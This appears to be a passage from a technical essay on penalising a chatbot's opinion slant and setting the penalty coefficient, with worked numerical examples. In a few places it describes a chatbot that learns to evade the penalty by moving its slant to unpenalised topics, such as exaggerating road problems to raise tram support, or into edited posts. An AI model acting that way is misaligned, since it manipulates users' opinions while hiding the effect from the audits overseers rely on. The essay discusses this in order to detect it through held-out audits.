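A person's opinions on different topics affect each other. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) represents this with a table of weights between topics, similar to the influence weights between people. Suppose a developer penalizes slant about the tram, and training leads the chatbot to exaggerate the problems with the town's roads instead. If satisfaction with the roads falls by 10 points, and each of those points adds 0.3 points of support for the tram, a survey about the tram would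 show the 3-point rise in support but not the 10-point fall in satisfaction with the roads.

Mariano and Frasca describe an extreme version in which the formula leaves out one direction of opinion altogether. The formula's best policy may then be to do nothing while opinions in that direction move further and further away.

The influence can also shift from a chatbot's answers to its edits. A penalty on its direct answers could leave its edits as slanted as before, because the two can lean in opposite directions, as they did on atheism in Tsirtsis and colleagues' audit.

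To test for both, the developer can train with a penalty on thirty topics and audit ten others in chat answers, edited posts and summaries. If slant on those ten rises after the penalty is added, some of the influence has probably moved to them. The developer should replace the ten topics regularly and repeat the audit whenever the model or its instructions change. A single guideline accounted for most of the bias in Grok's explanations, so a small change in wording can affect slant as much as a new model can.

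The audit also needs a test, because a developer can't rely on it to find an accidental slant if it misses one that researchers planted. Tsirtsis and colleagues added ideological viewpoints to the models' instructions and checked that the measured slant moved as expected. For example, as the added viewpoint became more conservative, the slant in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed.

### A cut-off in how people listen

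The first two penalties can point in the wrong direction if they assume averaging but people ignore views far from their own. In the earlier example with a 10-point cut-off, weakening the slant so that it pushed Maria by 9 points instead of 12 would raise her friends' combined shift from zero to 6.75 points, whereas plain averaging predicts a fall from 9 points to 6.75.

Researchers can test for a cut-off in social influence by randomly giving users weak, medium or strong versions of the same argument. If a user's friends average their opinions with the user's, their views will shift in proportion to how far the user was pushed. If the shift levels off or falls instead, there is probably some kind of cut-off.

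The cut-off may be gradual. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) discusses a rule under which the weight of another person's opinion falls with its distance from the listener's, following a bell curve whose width equals the listener's uncertainty. If the width is 10 points, a listener's opinion shifts most in response to someone 10 points away and less than half as much in response to someone 20 points away.

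Before using $D_2$, the developer should simulate towns with and without a cut-off and calculate the penalty under each assumption. If the version of the chatbot that causes less spillover differs between the two assumptions, the developer needs better data before using the penalty to choose a version. A cap on slant does not have this problem, because it requires no assumption about how people listen.

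### Setting the coefficient

The coefficient $\lambda$ has to be high enough to stop the slant, but not so high that small errors in measuring slant make the chatbot avoid useful answers.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) starts from a limit instead of a price. It compares people's expected preferences under an AI system with their preferences under a baseline, and sets both a budget for the total difference over time and a maximum for the difference at any one step. The paper leaves the size of the budget open and acknowledges that the problem is harder when people also influence each other. A developer could extend the idea by setting a budget for users and non-users together, and then looking for a coefficient that keeps the system within it:

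1. Choose the budget $B$ and a minimum standard of accuracy.
2. List plausible values for everything uncertain, including the size of the push, people's stubbornness, the users' downstream weights and whether there is a cut-off. Draw several hundred combinations.
3. Train small versions of the chatbot with different values of $\lambda$, and predict the total shift for each version in every combination.
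4. Pick the lowest $\lambda$ that stays within the budget in, say, 95% of the combinations.
5. Check that the resulting chatbot meets the accuracy standard, especially on questions where a correct answer should change people's minds.

For a simple example, suppose that raters like slant up to a point. An answer that pushes its user by $p$ points earns $0.5p - p^2/48$ more than a balanced one, so without a penalty, training settles on a push of 12. The developer uses a weight of 1 for everybody. If the predicted pushes are correct, training with the penalty settles on

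$$p = 12 - 24\lambda.$$

With a budget of 5 points of total shift per conversation, the lowest coefficient that works depends on the true downstream weight and on whether the predicted pushes are correct:

| Predicted push | True weight 1 | True weight 1.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Half the true push | 0.58 | 0.75 |

In this example, underestimating the push by half matters more than getting the weight wrong. If all four cases are equally likely, a coefficient of 0.6 keeps the shift within the budget in three of them. The coefficient has to be 0.75 to keep the shift within the budget in all four.

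The coefficient $\lambda$ also has an upper limit. Suppose the prediction model mistakes 3 points of what a nurse learns about aspirin for slant, and raters prefer the accurate answer to a vague one by 2 points. The accurate answer scores higher only if $3\lambda$ is less than 2, so $\lambda$ has to stay below 0.67. No coefficient can then satisfy all four cases and also keep the accurate answer ahead of the vague one. The developer has to improve the prediction of pushes or accept some risk of exceeding the budget.

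Mariano and Frasca derive a lower limit for recommenders that repeatedly respond to opinions they have influenced. If the penalty for recommending something far from a user's current view is negligible, a stable design is guaranteed when

$$w_{\text{opinion}} > \frac{w_{\text{engagement}}^2}{4\,w_{\text{effort}}}.$$

Here $w_{\text{opinion}}$ is the combined penalty on opinion change and extreme opinions, $w_{\text{engagement}}$ is the reward for engagement, and $w_{\text{effort}}$ is the penalty for strong recommendations. Doubling the engagement reward quadruples the opinion penalty needed for this guarantee. Below that limit, the best-scoring policy may let opinions drift without bound, or there may be no best policy. A chatbot developer can't use the formula directly, because it assumes a specific opinion model, but should check $\lambda$ again whenever the engagement reward changes.

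After release, the developer can adjust the coefficient using the total shift $\hat D$ estimated from the withheld survey panel:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat D - B)\right).$$

The step size $\eta$ should be small, so that one noisy survey has little effect. If $\eta$ is 0.02 and the panel points to a shift of 8 points instead of the allowed 5, the coefficient rises from 0.6 to 0.66. Another rise of that size would take it past 0.67, where vague answers about aspirin start to score higher than clear ones. At that point the developer should tighten the cap on slant or withdraw the version.
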